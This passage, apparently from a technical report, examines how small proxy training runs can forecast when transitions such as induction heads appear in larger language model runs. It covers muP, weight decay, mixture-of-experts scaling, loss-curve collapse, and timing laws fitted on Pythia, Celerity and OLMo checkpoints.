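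The best learning rate schedule also changes shape with run length. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried 4,842 schedules that could only stay level or step down, and picked the best for each of five run lengths, the longest about 1.2 billion tokens. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. Short runs did better if they lowered the learning rate near their end, when a longer run would still keep it high. A developer who wants a proxy to preview the start of the full run should therefore give it the full run's schedule rather than one tuned for its own length, even if that makes the proxy a worse model.

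### Weight decay

At each step, weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction η × λ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. An update therefore fades over about 1/(η × λ) steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps.

muP lowers the learning rate of hidden weights as width grows, which also weakens their decay. In the earlier example of a transfer from width 256 to 4,096, the hidden learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0000625. If λ stays at 0.1, updates in the wide model fade over 160,000 steps instead of 10,000. To keep the two alike, λ for hidden weights has to rise in proportion to width, here to 1.6.

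This probably explains part of Zhou and colleagues' claim, drawn from earlier research, that muP transfer works mainly early in training unless the developer also adjusts weight decay. After the first 1,000 steps of the example, the narrow model has lost only about a tenth of an early update to decay, and the wide one has lost almost nothing. After 100,000 steps, the narrow model has lost nearly all of its early updates, while the wide one still keeps more than half. Vyas and colleagues found that narrow networks fall behind later in training, which is a separate reason to trust a narrow proxy more at the start.

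Lingle found that without weight decay, the best learning rate was the same at widths 128, 512 and 2,048. With a decay of 0.1, the best rate at width 128 was a quarter of the best rate at the two larger widths. He suggests leaving weight decay out of the proxy and adding it only to the full model. That is sensible for choosing a learning rate, but a proxy without decay follows a different training path from the full run, whose transitions it is meant to predict.

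Weight decay alone can also change when a run reaches a given loss. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, trained a model of about 930 million parameters twice with identical settings, except that in one run the decay became weaker as the learning rate fell. That run reached a loss of 2.675 after 264,000 steps, and the other took 374,000. A forecast based on when the proxy reached a given loss would have been off by about 30% because of the decay rule alone. Most of the rules in this section come from work on AdamW, but Apte used Muon, an optimizer that updates whole weight matrices and that developers have increasingly adopted in place of AdamW since 2025.

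The table below gives Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rules for AdamW when the full run is four times larger than the proxy in one respect. The depth row uses a factor of 1/L.

| Full run has 4 times the | Learning rate, hidden weights | Weight decay, hidden weights | Steps in the run | Steps for an update to fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | ÷ 4 | × 4 | same | same |
| Depth | same | same | same | same |
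| Batch size, same tokens | × 2 | × 2 | ÷ 4 | ÷ 4 |
| Tokens, same batch size | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 | × 4 | × 4 |

The last two columns always change together. Under all of these rules, updates fade over the same fraction of the run.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many parallel sub-networks (the experts), and a small component, the router, sends each token to a few of them. Such a model has far fewer active parameters, the ones that process a given token, than total parameters. A proxy can differ from the full run in the number of experts, their size and how many each token uses.

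*μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) called extending muP to mixture-of-experts models an open challenge, and there are now several competing recipes. *Let's Scale Step by Step* keeps the size of each expert's inner layer and the number of active experts fixed, and adds more experts as the model widens. Each expert's inputs and outputs then change only with width, so the usual width rule still applies. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that also covers depth and the size of the experts. With the number of training tokens fixed, its settings transferred between models of 51 million and 2 billion total parameters. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes another parametrization.

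Even if the learning rate transfers perfectly, a skill may form later in the large run when that model has more experts. An average expert trains on an eighth of the tokens if each token uses 4 of 32 experts, but only a thirty-second if each token uses 4 of 128. A skill that depends on one expert might then need four times as many training tokens to form in the larger model, although the router could change this by sending the relevant tokens to the same expert.

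The largest reported failure of muP transfer involves this kind of model. Zhou and colleagues tuned settings on a proxy with 2 billion total parameters, trained on about 200 billion tokens. They then transferred the settings to models with 4 billion and 12 billion total parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a single learning rate for the whole network, from a formula fitted to smaller runs:

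learning rate = 38.5 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The models with the fitted learning rate did clearly better on general-knowledge tests in English and Chinese, and at 12 billion parameters they were consistently ahead during training.

It isn't clear which rule failed, because the transfer combined rules for width, depth, weight decay, run length and experts. Depth can't be the only cause, since the 4-billion-parameter model had the same depth as the proxy. The run-length rule is a plausible cause. Zhou and colleagues took it from Mlodozeniec and colleagues and used it with a constant learning rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had tested it only with a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve, and warned that it might not hold for other schedules.

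They also looked for the benefit muP is supposed to bring and didn't find it. Tuning separate learning rates for the embeddings, router, hidden weights and output weights gave no significant improvement over one shared rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had found a large benefit from separate settings in a 50-million-parameter model, which needed 2.3 times as much training to match that performance with shared settings. In a model of over a billion parameters the benefit was roughly 30%, so it may keep shrinking with scale.

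This failure concerns the quality of the settings, and a badly tuned model can still go through its transitions on a predictable schedule. But the failure weakens the argument that a proxy matched by these rules must resemble the full run. The 12-billion-parameter target is the largest in these transfer tests, and the most direct evidence on transitions stops at about the same size, so applying either to a frontier run means extrapolating.

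### Loss-curve collapse

The rules so far say how to adjust settings one at a time. Loss-curve collapse gives developers a way to check whether whole runs match. The method of Qiu and colleagues converts each point on a loss curve into a normalised loss:

normalised loss at x = (loss at x − offset) / (final loss − offset)

Here x is the fraction of training completed. Subtracting the offset, an estimate of the irreducible loss, leaves only the reducible part.

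Their explanation for the collapse starts from a common pattern in language models, where the reducible loss is the sum of one part that falls as a power of the tokens seen and another that falls as a power of model size. Suppose a small model finishes with 0.2 of loss from each part, and the token part falls as 1/√tokens. A quarter of the way through training, the token part was twice as large, so the reducible loss was 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, or 1.5 times its final value. A larger model, trained on proportionally more text, finishes with 0.1 from each part. A quarter of the way through, its reducible loss was 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, also 1.5 times its final value. The larger model's reducible loss is half the small model's at each fraction of training, so the normalised curves are identical.

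The cancellation works only if the two parts keep the same ratio in every model. Training each model for the compute-optimal length keeps that ratio constant. When Qiu and colleagues gave larger chess models too much data, the curves separated, even though the final losses were only slightly worse. Their models were small and trained without weight decay, and they asked for tests at larger scale.

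Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, ran those tests at Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. They found that curves align in language models of about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters if three things match: the learning rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and the AdamW timescale τ. The timescale is the number of steps over which updates fade, divided by the number of steps in the run:

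τ = 1/(η × λ × T) = B/(η × λ × D)

T is the number of steps, and η is the peak learning rate before muP rescales it for each layer. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, τ is 0.1, so the final weights mostly reflect the last tenth or so of training.

Each of the three controls part of the curve's shape:

- **The timescale** determines how quickly the model loses the effects of its random starting weights and how much noise remains. In a simplified model with a constant learning rate, the error left over from the starting weights shrinks as e^(−2x/τ), while the noise settles at a level proportional to 1/τ. A tenth of the way through training, a run with τ = 0.1 has 14% of its starting error left, and a run with τ = 0.5 has 67%.
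- **Tokens per parameter** determines how soon returns diminish. A model that sees more text for its size makes more of its progress early and then flattens out.
- **The schedule** determines when noise fades. Lowering the learning rate near the end averages over more updates, which produces a final drop in loss.

In the simplified model, the only other quantity that could depend on model size is the curvature of the loss. It multiplies the whole loss curve, so dividing by the final loss removes it, as long as little of the starting error remains at the end of training. Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by dividing by the final training loss, with no offset.

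In tests on models of 610 million parameters, the normalised loss curves had nearly the same shape whenever the timescale τ was the same, whether the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size had been varied. So a proxy with the same τ doesn't have to match each of these settings separately to match the shape of the loss curve.

Researchers also disagree about whether the timescale τ should change with run length. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rules keep τ constant however long the run is, while earlier work by Bergsma's group found that the best τ falls as tokens per parameter rise. The two are consistent when model size and training text grow in proportion, but not when the same model trains for longer.

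### Celerity and Llama 2

Bergsma and colleagues trained Celerity, a family of models designed so that their loss curves collapse onto one another. The models come in five sizes, from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and three bands, trained on 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. Width grows from 640 to 2,048 and depth from 13 to 40 layers, with settings rescaled by CompleteP, which they found more efficient and reliable than muP alone. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter uses compute most efficiently. They estimate that training on 234 takes 67% more compute to reach the same loss, but the model is 62% smaller.

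The curves aligned closely at 80 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter they differed slightly early in training, which Bergsma and colleagues attribute to warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak. Warm-up lasted 10% of the tokens or 375 million tokens, whichever was less, so it took up about 6% of the run for the smallest model in this group and 0.5% for the largest. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' curves diverged late in training because their loss on the training text fell more than expected while their loss on unseen text did not.

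In Meta's Llama 2 family, both the timescale and the number of tokens per parameter varied with model size, and the normalised curves don't align, so the curve of a small Llama 2 model isn't a good guide to the curve of a large one. This isn't a sign of bad training, since developers often give small models more text per parameter so that they perform well for their size.

Developers can use collapse to predict loss curves over a large range of compute. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalised curve to runs of 111-million-parameter models, and the formula closely matched the curve of a 3.3-billion-parameter model that took about 1,000 times as much compute to train. Developers can also detect faults in a run by looking for departures from the expected curve.

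### How far collapse helps with transitions

A transition may barely show in the total loss, so the loss curves of two runs can line up even if their circuits form at different times. Smoothing the curves makes this more likely. Bergsma and colleagues averaged each curve over 100 steps, or about 550 million tokens at the batch size of the largest Celerity model, which is enough to blur a brief bump.

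The evidence for collapse is also weakest at the start of training, when induction heads form. Qiu and colleagues left out the first billion tokens when they fitted their power laws, and Bergsma and colleagues ignored the first 20% of each run when they measured the accuracy of their formula.

The larger problem is that collapse aligns runs by fraction of training. At 80 tokens per parameter, the smallest Celerity model trains on 24 billion tokens and the largest on 312 billion. If induction heads formed at about 2.1 billion tokens in both, as Howe found for several sizes of Pythia, they would appear 9% of the way through the small run and 0.7% of the way through the large one. A developer who used the collapsed curves to predict when they would form in the large run would expect them at 27 billion tokens, 13 times too late.

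The Pythia models can't be used to determine whether transitions occur at a fixed token count or a fixed fraction of training, because they all saw the same amount of text. Their tokens per parameter fall as the models grow, so their loss curves shouldn't be expected to collapse. The Celerity models are designed to keep tokens per parameter constant, but the published evidence on them concerns loss and the scores of finished models. Measuring when induction heads form across Celerity's sizes would directly test whether loss-curve collapse helps predict when circuits form.

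Collapse should help more with late changes that depend on the learning rate schedule. If a skill appears only when the learning rate falls and the noise in the weights fades, it should appear at a similar fraction of training in runs with the same schedule and timescale.

Comparing runs by the ratio of their current loss to their final loss could also help forecast abilities that appear at a particular loss, such as those that Du and colleagues found to improve once loss fell below about 2.2. Suppose a proxy finishes at a loss of 2.4 and never shows the ability, and scaling laws predict a final loss of 2.0 for the full run. A loss of 2.2 is then 1.1 times the full run's final loss. The developer can find the fraction of training at which the proxy's loss was 1.1 times its own final value, and forecast that the ability will appear at the same fraction of the full run. The threshold has to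 come from another model trained on the same mixture of text, because the proxy never reaches it.

This forecast is very sensitive to errors in the predicted loss because loss curves are flat. The main term in Bergsma and colleagues' formula falls as x^(−0.05). On a curve with only that term, the loss reaches 1.1 times its final value about 15% of the way through training. If the predicted final loss is 1% too high or too low, the run actually reaches that same loss about 12% or 18% of the way through, respectively. A 1% error in loss becomes an error of about 20% in the date, before counting any uncertainty about the threshold.

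### What a proxy must match

A proxy smaller than the full run can't match it in both total tokens and tokens per parameter. A proxy with a thirtieth of the parameters uses about a thirtieth of the full run's compute if it trains on the same text, and about a nine-hundredth if it trains on a thirtieth of the text. The longer proxy run is safer for forecasting early transitions because it can use the full run's batches and schedule at every step. The shorter one should have a loss curve of the right shape, so it suits changes that depend on the schedule or on loss. Training both would take less than 4% of the full run's compute, and the gap between their forecasts would show how much depends on whether progress is measured in total tokens or tokens per parameter.

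Developers also have to establish muP's proxy settings again for every new architecture, as Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026) note in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*. In Lingle's tests, the learning rate stopped transferring reliably after either of two small changes: adding trainable scaling factors to the normalisation layers, or dividing attention scores by √d instead of d.

| What to match | How | Main doubt |
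|---|---|---|
| Training text | Same mixture and tokenizer, in the same order where possible | Reusing text may weaken the match |
| Architecture | Same normalisation, activation function and attention scaling | Small changes can break transfer |
| Optimizer | Same optimizer and same version of weight decay | Most rules come from AdamW |
| Width | muP with one base width for both runs, and a proxy at least 256 wide | Narrow proxies fall behind later in training |
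| Depth | Same number of layers, or scale block outputs by 1/L | Studies disagree about 1/√L |
| Batch size | Same batch, or scale learning rate and weight decay as √B | Fails for very large batches |
| Learning rate schedule | Same shape, with warm-up taking the same fraction of the run | The best schedule changes with run length |
| Weight decay | Same AdamW timescale | The best timescale may change with tokens per parameter |
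| Experts | Same expert size and number of active experts | Each expert sees fewer tokens as experts multiply |
| Amount of text | Same total tokens for early transitions, same tokens per parameter for late ones | Few tests on real transitions |
| Chance | Several seeds, to measure the spread in dates | The full run has only one seed |

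## When do induction heads form, and does model size change the date?

Researchers have measured the timing of induction heads better than any other transition's. In models from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the date they form depends mainly on how much text goes into each optimizer step, and model size makes no detectable difference. A small proxy can therefore forecast the date in a larger run if it uses the same batch size and context length, or if the developer corrects for the difference. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for this correction. It works well on the models they fitted it to, but it seems to be far off on at least one other family.

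### How the circuit works

Induction takes two attention heads in different layers. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a previous-token head first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" also holds information about "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the position of "sat" because it holds that information, and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. A one-layer model can't do this, because the second head needs the first head's output.

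Olsson and colleagues point out that this is a general rule and not a stored list of word pairs, so it also works on tokens that have never appeared together. They therefore defined induction heads by what they do with random tokens, where knowledge of language is no help. The standard measure is the prefix-matching score:

1. Draw 50 random tokens and write the sequence out twice in a row.
2. At each token of the second copy, record the share of the head's attention that goes to the token that followed its earlier occurrence.
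3. Average the 50 shares.

A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. Researchers usually report the score of the best head in the model.

The score measures where a head attends, not whether the model can copy. Aoyama and colleagues also tracked how strongly the best head raised the right token's logit, the model's accuracy (how often its top prediction was right), and how highly it ranked the right token. In a 125-million-parameter model, the score and these three measures all changed abruptly at around the same time. Accuracy changed slightly later, because a token that moves from last place to second still counts as a wrong answer.

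### Why the date looked like a constant

Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. This difference grew abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and then stayed constant. Later papers sometimes quote a different range. Aoyama and colleagues, for example, cite the study for a window of 1 to 3 billion tokens.

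Induction heads can form after different amounts of text under different training settings, despite this narrow window. Research on human reading had seemed to support a fixed amount. In every size of Pythia, the model's estimates of how surprising each word is predicted human reading times best after about 2 billion training tokens and then got worse, so some researchers treated 2 billion as a meaningful number. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tested this by training small GPT-2-style models with a range of batch sizes. Induction heads appeared in these models at about 64 million tokens, and on three of four reading datasets, the point of best prediction moved with them. The 2 billion figure came from the training settings that all Pythia models share.

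### The timing law

In the follow-up paper, Aoyama and colleagues tried to predict the date from the settings alone. They trained GPT-2-style models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English web text. Each run saved 30 checkpoints, spaced closely at first and 100 million tokens apart after the first 100 million. For the 50-million-parameter model, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 passages at a context length of 1,024 tokens, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens at a batch size of 16. They also measured six existing Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. All the evidence on models above 350 million parameters comes from these Pythia runs, which they did not control.

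To date the transition, they fitted three straight segments to each model's curve of prefix-matching scores: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. The date is the point where the flat start ends. Across 35 models, this formula gave the best fit:

tokens seen when induction heads form = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages per batch, C is the context length in tokens, and e^13.26 is about 574,000. When the batch size doubles, the transition takes 55% more tokens but 23% fewer steps. When the context length doubles, it takes 30% more tokens but 35% fewer steps.

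Both exponents would be 0 if only the amount of text mattered, and 1 if only the number of steps mattered. The measured values lie in between because a step on more text teaches the model more, but not proportionally more. The square-root argument for batch size in the previous section implies an exponent of 0.5, fairly close to the measured 0.63.

The formula's predictions correlate with the observed dates at r = .986. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. But the dates range from about 20 million tokens to over a billion, and a correlation over such a wide range can hide sizeable errors in single cases. They repeated six of their configurations with three seeds each, which allows a direct check:

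| Batch (passages) | Context (tokens) | Measured date in steps | Date from the law in steps | Measured date in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

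The law's predicted dates are off by a factor of up to 1.6. Variation between seeds explains little of this error, since its standard deviation was between 2% and 16% of the date. The law also predicts the same date for every seed, so a more accurate forecast of an individual run requires measurements from that run.

The measured number of steps before the transition also seems to level off as batch size grows. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 cut the number of steps by a factor of 3.3, but increasing it again to 512 cut the number by only a sixth. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that once a batch is large enough to give a gradient with little noise, a larger one no longer reduces the number of steps. The checkpoints are 100 million tokens apart, or about 760 steps at a batch size of 128, so testing this would require more closely spaced checkpoints. Whether the number of steps levels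 off is the most important open question about the law, because large training runs use far bigger batches than these.

The law may also fail for long contexts. In some runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the transition seemed to come later as the context grew. A longer passage contains more repetition to learn from, but the head also has to find the right token among more candidates. Aoyama and colleagues offer this only as a plausible explanation, and say the law may describe only the range in which the added repetition helps more than the added candidates hurt.

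### How firmly the evidence rules out an effect of size

Aoyama and colleagues first fitted the law with model size as a third predictor. Size was the only one of the three that was not significant (p = .966), and this held for all four measures of induction. The best estimate is that a model 100 times larger forms induction heads about 1% earlier, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% earlier to 78% later, so a moderate effect of size remains possible.

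The interval is so wide because of the study's design. The three model sizes trained for the paper differ mostly in depth, with 2, 12 and 24 layers, while width only ranges from 768 to 1,024. The only larger models in the fit are Pythia models, whose early public checkpoints are about a factor of two apart, so a shift in the date somewhat smaller than that could go undetected. The paper describes the range of sizes as more than three orders of magnitude, but 6.9 billion parameters is about 140 times 50 million, which is slightly over two orders of magnitude.

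Still, the result agrees with Vyas and colleagues' finding that networks of different widths behave most alike early in training, which is when induction heads form. A two-layer model also gave about the same date as a 24-layer one, which is encouraging for small proxies. Frontier models are much larger than any in this data and probably use larger batches, so applying the law to them extrapolates in both model size and batch size. The most direct evidence on transitions of any kind stops at about 12 billion parameters.

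### Pythia: 0.8, 2.1 or 6 billion tokens

Every Pythia model trains on batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. (Aoyama and Wilcox give the batch as 2,048, but the token counts of Pythia's checkpoints imply 1,024.) The law then gives

574,000 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens,

which is step 391.

Induction heads appear later in the public checkpoints. Howe measured five Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters at step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens. Their best induction score was 0.019, and they predicted repeated random tokens hardly better than new ones. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000, the score was 0.93 and the loss on repeated tokens was 9.7 lower, which indicates nearly perfect copying. The heads formed during those 488 steps, but there are no public checkpoints in between to date the change more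 precisely.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The law predicts when the score starts to rise, while the 2.1 billion figure is the first checkpoint at which the rise is complete. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted their formula to copying accuracy, which improves slightly later, and that version gives 0.95 billion tokens for Pythia. But the score was still flat at 1.07 billion, so the law remains early by at least 30%. The table above includes errors of that size. The flattening would also explain the remaining error. If heads need about 800 steps however large the batch, as in the largest-batch runs above, they would form in Pythia at about 1.7 billion tokens, inside the observed window.

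Sparse checkpoints can distort the date much further. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, dates induction heads in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to about 6 billion tokens, because the main analysis skips from step 512 to step 3,000. Another table in the paper includes step 1,000, where one head already attends to the right token 125 times as much as to other tokens. Published dates for what is probably the same event in the same model family are therefore 0.8, 2.1 and 6 billion tokens. A developer who compares a proxy with a full run should use the same measure, threshold and checkpoint spacing in both, or differences in method could look like an effect of size.

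### Celerity and the choice of time axis

Pythia can't show which time axis is right. The Celerity models of Bergsma and colleagues would be a better test, because they differ in both batch size and total number of tokens. The paper defines batch size as tokens per step, but the settings it lists are 176 for the smallest model and 672 for the largest. A batch of 176 tokens would be a small part of one passage, since the context length is 8,192, so these numbers must count passages. At 20 tokens per parameter, the law gives these dates:

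| | 300 million parameters | 3.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per batch | 176 | 672 |
| Tokens per step | 1.4 million | 5.5 million |
| Tokens in the whole run | 6 billion | 78 billion |
| Induction heads form, in tokens | 0.46 billion | 1.06 billion |
| In steps | 317 | 193 |
| As a fraction of training | 7.6% | 1.4% |

If a developer uses the small model as a proxy for the large one and the law is right, each of the simple time axes gives a wrong forecast. Assuming the transition happens at the same token count in both models puts it 2.3 times too early. Assuming the same step count puts it 1.6 times too late, and assuming the same fraction of training, the axis on which loss curves collapse, puts it 5.6 times too late. In the previous section's Celerity example, heads formed at the same token count in every model, which the law predicts only when all the models share a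 batch size and a context length.

These dates are rough because the 8,192-token context is four times the longest in the fit, and the law may already fail at 4,096. If the step count levels off near 800, the heads would form at about 1.2 billion tokens in the small model and 4.5 billion in the large one. A forecast from the small model would then give the right step count for the large one, but its token count would be too low by a factor of 3.8.

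Learning-rate warm-up lasts 375 million tokens in these two Celerity runs, compared with 10 million in the runs behind the law. The small model's predicted date, 0.46 billion tokens, therefore falls just after the learning rate peaks. Because the model learns more slowly during warm-up, the real date is probably later.

If the proxy uses the full run's batch size and context length, the law gives the same transition date for any model size, whether measured in tokens or steps, because model size is not in the formula. The fraction of training completed would still be misleading. In a 300-million-parameter proxy with batches of 672 passages, the transition would come 18% of the way through a 6-billion-token run.

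### How much repetition the text must contain

Induction heads help only when text repeats itself, and they never form if there is too little repetition. Aoyama and colleagues measure repetition by its frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.33. Only one of these repeats, the last "the", is followed by the same word as before ("cat"), so the reliability is also 0.33.

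They generated artificial text with 60 combinations of the two numbers and trained a two-layer model on each. A fitted boundary separates the models that formed induction heads from those that did not:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Induction heads need a reliability of about 0.20 to form when the frequency is 0.5, and about 0.37 when it is 0.1. These thresholds mark where the fitted prefix-matching score is one-half, so weaker heads can form slightly below them. Reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency, and at a reliability of 0.1 no heads formed however often tokens repeated. Near the boundary, other properties of the text determine whether heads form. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, they formed in only one of nine artificial languages, the one that combined realistic word frequencies with groups of similar words.

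The boundary appears too strict for natural text. Web text cut into 64-token passages has an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07, far below the boundary, yet models trained on such passages did form induction heads. A likely reason is that repetition in natural text is concentrated in certain passages, while the artificial text spread it evenly. So a developer can't rule out induction heads by checking a corpus against the formula.

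In two experiments on natural text, induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair. Above that level of repetition, more of it made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they formed (p = .12). Passages of 1,024 tokens with no repeated pair are very rare, so ordinary pretraining is unlikely to fall below the threshold. The threshold could matter for a developer who cuts costs by training the proxy on very short passages, or who trains on unusual text such as isolated short records.

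### What the law leaves out

The law has no term for the learning rate, because Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak, 0.0005, for every model. Howe's experiments on two-layer models suggest that the learning rate matters a great deal. Halving it made the last phase before induction 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made that phase 2.35 times as long. The phase took up a fairly constant share of the time to induction, so each change probably made induction heads form roughly twice as late. The law predicts only 29% more steps when the batch size is halved, so its batch exponent may also depend on the setting.

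This affects full runs because longer runs work best with lower learning rates. Two runs of different lengths could then form induction heads at different times, even with the same batch size and context length, because each used the best learning rate for its length.

The law also leaves out the training corpus. Aoyama and colleagues measured repetition in several public text collections but did not retrain their models on them. In passages of 1,024 tokens, reliability was 0.54 in the Pile, Pythia's training text, and 0.14 in the web text they used. More repetition should make Pythia's heads form at least as easily, but they formed later than the law predicts. The tokenizer also matters, because a tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary splits words into more pieces and creates more repeated pairs.

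The training text can also delay induction heads by making a simpler strategy useful. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences in which the best strategy is to track which token follows which. The models first learned to count single tokens and only later switched, rapidly, to tracking pairs. The paper presents evidence that the simpler strategy delayed the better one. A corpus in which such shortcuts work well could therefore delay induction heads even if batch size and context length stay the same.

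### OLMo: later dates and missing checkpoints

OLMo differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer and training text, so it can be used to test the effect of factors the law omits. Its dates are later, though sparse checkpoints make most of them uncertain. In the table, Howe's dates are for copying ability, and Xu's are for when several heads pass an attention threshold.

| Models | Last checkpoint before | First checkpoint after | Measured by |
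|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 to 410 million parameters | 1.07 billion tokens | 2.1 billion | Howe |
| OLMo-1 | 8 billion | 12 billion | Howe |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 21 billion | Howe |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 23 billion | Xu |
| OLMoE, 1 billion active parameters | None | 20 billion, its first checkpoint | Xu |

The OLMoE row gives only an upper limit, because the first public checkpoint of this mixture-of-experts model, at 20 billion tokens, already contains at least five induction heads. The OLMo-2 row narrows the date only to a 20-fold range. Xu's date for OLMo depends heavily on the definition of formation. Of the three heads in the finished model's circuit, one passes the threshold at the earliest checkpoint (2 billion tokens), two pass it at 10 billion, and all three pass it at 23 billion.

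OLMo-1 is the hardest case for the law because its copying ability was still weak at 8 billion tokens. Its loss on repeated tokens was lower by only 0.71 at that checkpoint, while Howe's threshold was 2. OLMo's first 1,000 steps cover about 4 billion tokens, or 4 million per step. If its passages are 2,048 tokens long, the law puts the start of the rise at about 1.3 billion tokens. The rise had begun by 8 billion tokens, so the checkpoint doesn't directly contradict the law. But Pythia went from almost no copying to nearly perfect copying within one doubling of its training text, while OLMo's ability was still developing at six times the predicted starting point. Nobody has shown whether OLMo's text, learning rate or architecture causes the delay.

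Models that form induction heads at the same point in training can still differ later. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads, with the best score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Xu compared the first heads to perform induction with those performing it at the end of training in three models. In each model, only about a third of the heads in either group were in both. A proxy might forecast when the ability appears in a full run, but not whether it will last or which heads will perform it at the end.

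### Forecasting from a measured proxy

The law is more reliable as a ratio than as a source of absolute dates. If the proxy and the full run share the same text, tokenizer, architecture and learning rate schedule, those factors probably shift both dates by a similar proportion. The developer can measure the proxy's date and use the law only to correct for batch size:

full-run date = proxy date × (full-run batch ÷ proxy batch)^0.63

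Suppose the 300-million-parameter Celerity model formed induction heads at 0.6 billion tokens instead of the predicted 0.46 billion. The large model's batch is 3.8 times as big, which multiplies the token count by 2.33 if the exponent is 0.63, so the forecast is 1.4 billion tokens. If larger batches no longer reduce the number of steps needed, the exponent is 1 and the forecast is 2.3 billion. The developer would then watch the full run closely from somewhat before 1.4 billion tokens to somewhat after 2.3 billion, a window of about 1% of its training.

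Training the proxy with the full run's batch size, context length and learning rate schedule would be simpler, because it removes the need for the correction. Its training can stop soon after the heads form. Five billion tokens on the 300-million-parameter model would take about 0.5% of the compute for the full 3.9-billion-parameter run. This forecast still assumes that model size has no effect, and for this 13-fold difference in size, the confidence interval on that assumption runs from about 28% early to 38% late.

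## Do other stages of training keep their timing as models grow?

The order of events in training is more consistent across model sizes than their timing. Both small and large models learn how common words are before they learn which words follow one another. But larger models reach some stages sooner and others later, and even at a fixed model size, the timing of some stages changes with the corpus or the training settings. Loss may predict when a few abilities appear more reliably than token or step counts do, though the evidence for this is thin.

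Most of the evidence comes from the Pythia models, which share one architecture and saw their training text in the same order (*Pythia*, 2023), so differences in data can't explain differences in timing between sizes. But agreement between Pythia sizes can't show which time axis is right. The developers also didn't match the sizes with muP, so some of the differences below might disappear in a properly matched proxy.

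### From single words to longer sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. The n-gram probability of a word is how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in a body of text. With n = 1, this is the word's frequency. With n = 3, "tea" gets a high probability after "cup of", whatever came before those two words.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether different models pass through stages of n-gram-like behaviour in the same order. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints from models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two non-transformer architectures. At each checkpoint they recorded the probability the model gave to about 78,000 words, in sentences that none of the models had trained on. They correlated these with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5, calculated from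 the model's own training text. The predictions came to resemble single-word frequencies first, then two-word sequences, then longer ones, and this order was the same across architectures, training texts and sizes.

The correlations overlap, because a word that is common overall is often common after a particular phrase too. To separate them, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

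log P(model) = a × log P(1-gram) + b × log P(5-gram) + c × similarity + constant

Here similarity measures how close a word's meaning is to that of the words before it. In the first stage, a rises sharply from about zero while b stays near zero or dips slightly below it. In the second, a falls and b rises. In the third, both stabilize. Every model went through all three stages.

Larger models moved further along the same path, with a falling lower and b rising higher. This suggests that small models keep relying on simple frequencies because they lack capacity. A proxy can therefore show when the second stage begins in a full run but not how far it will go. If a developer defines a transition as the point where a drops below a fixed value, a small enough proxy may never reach it.

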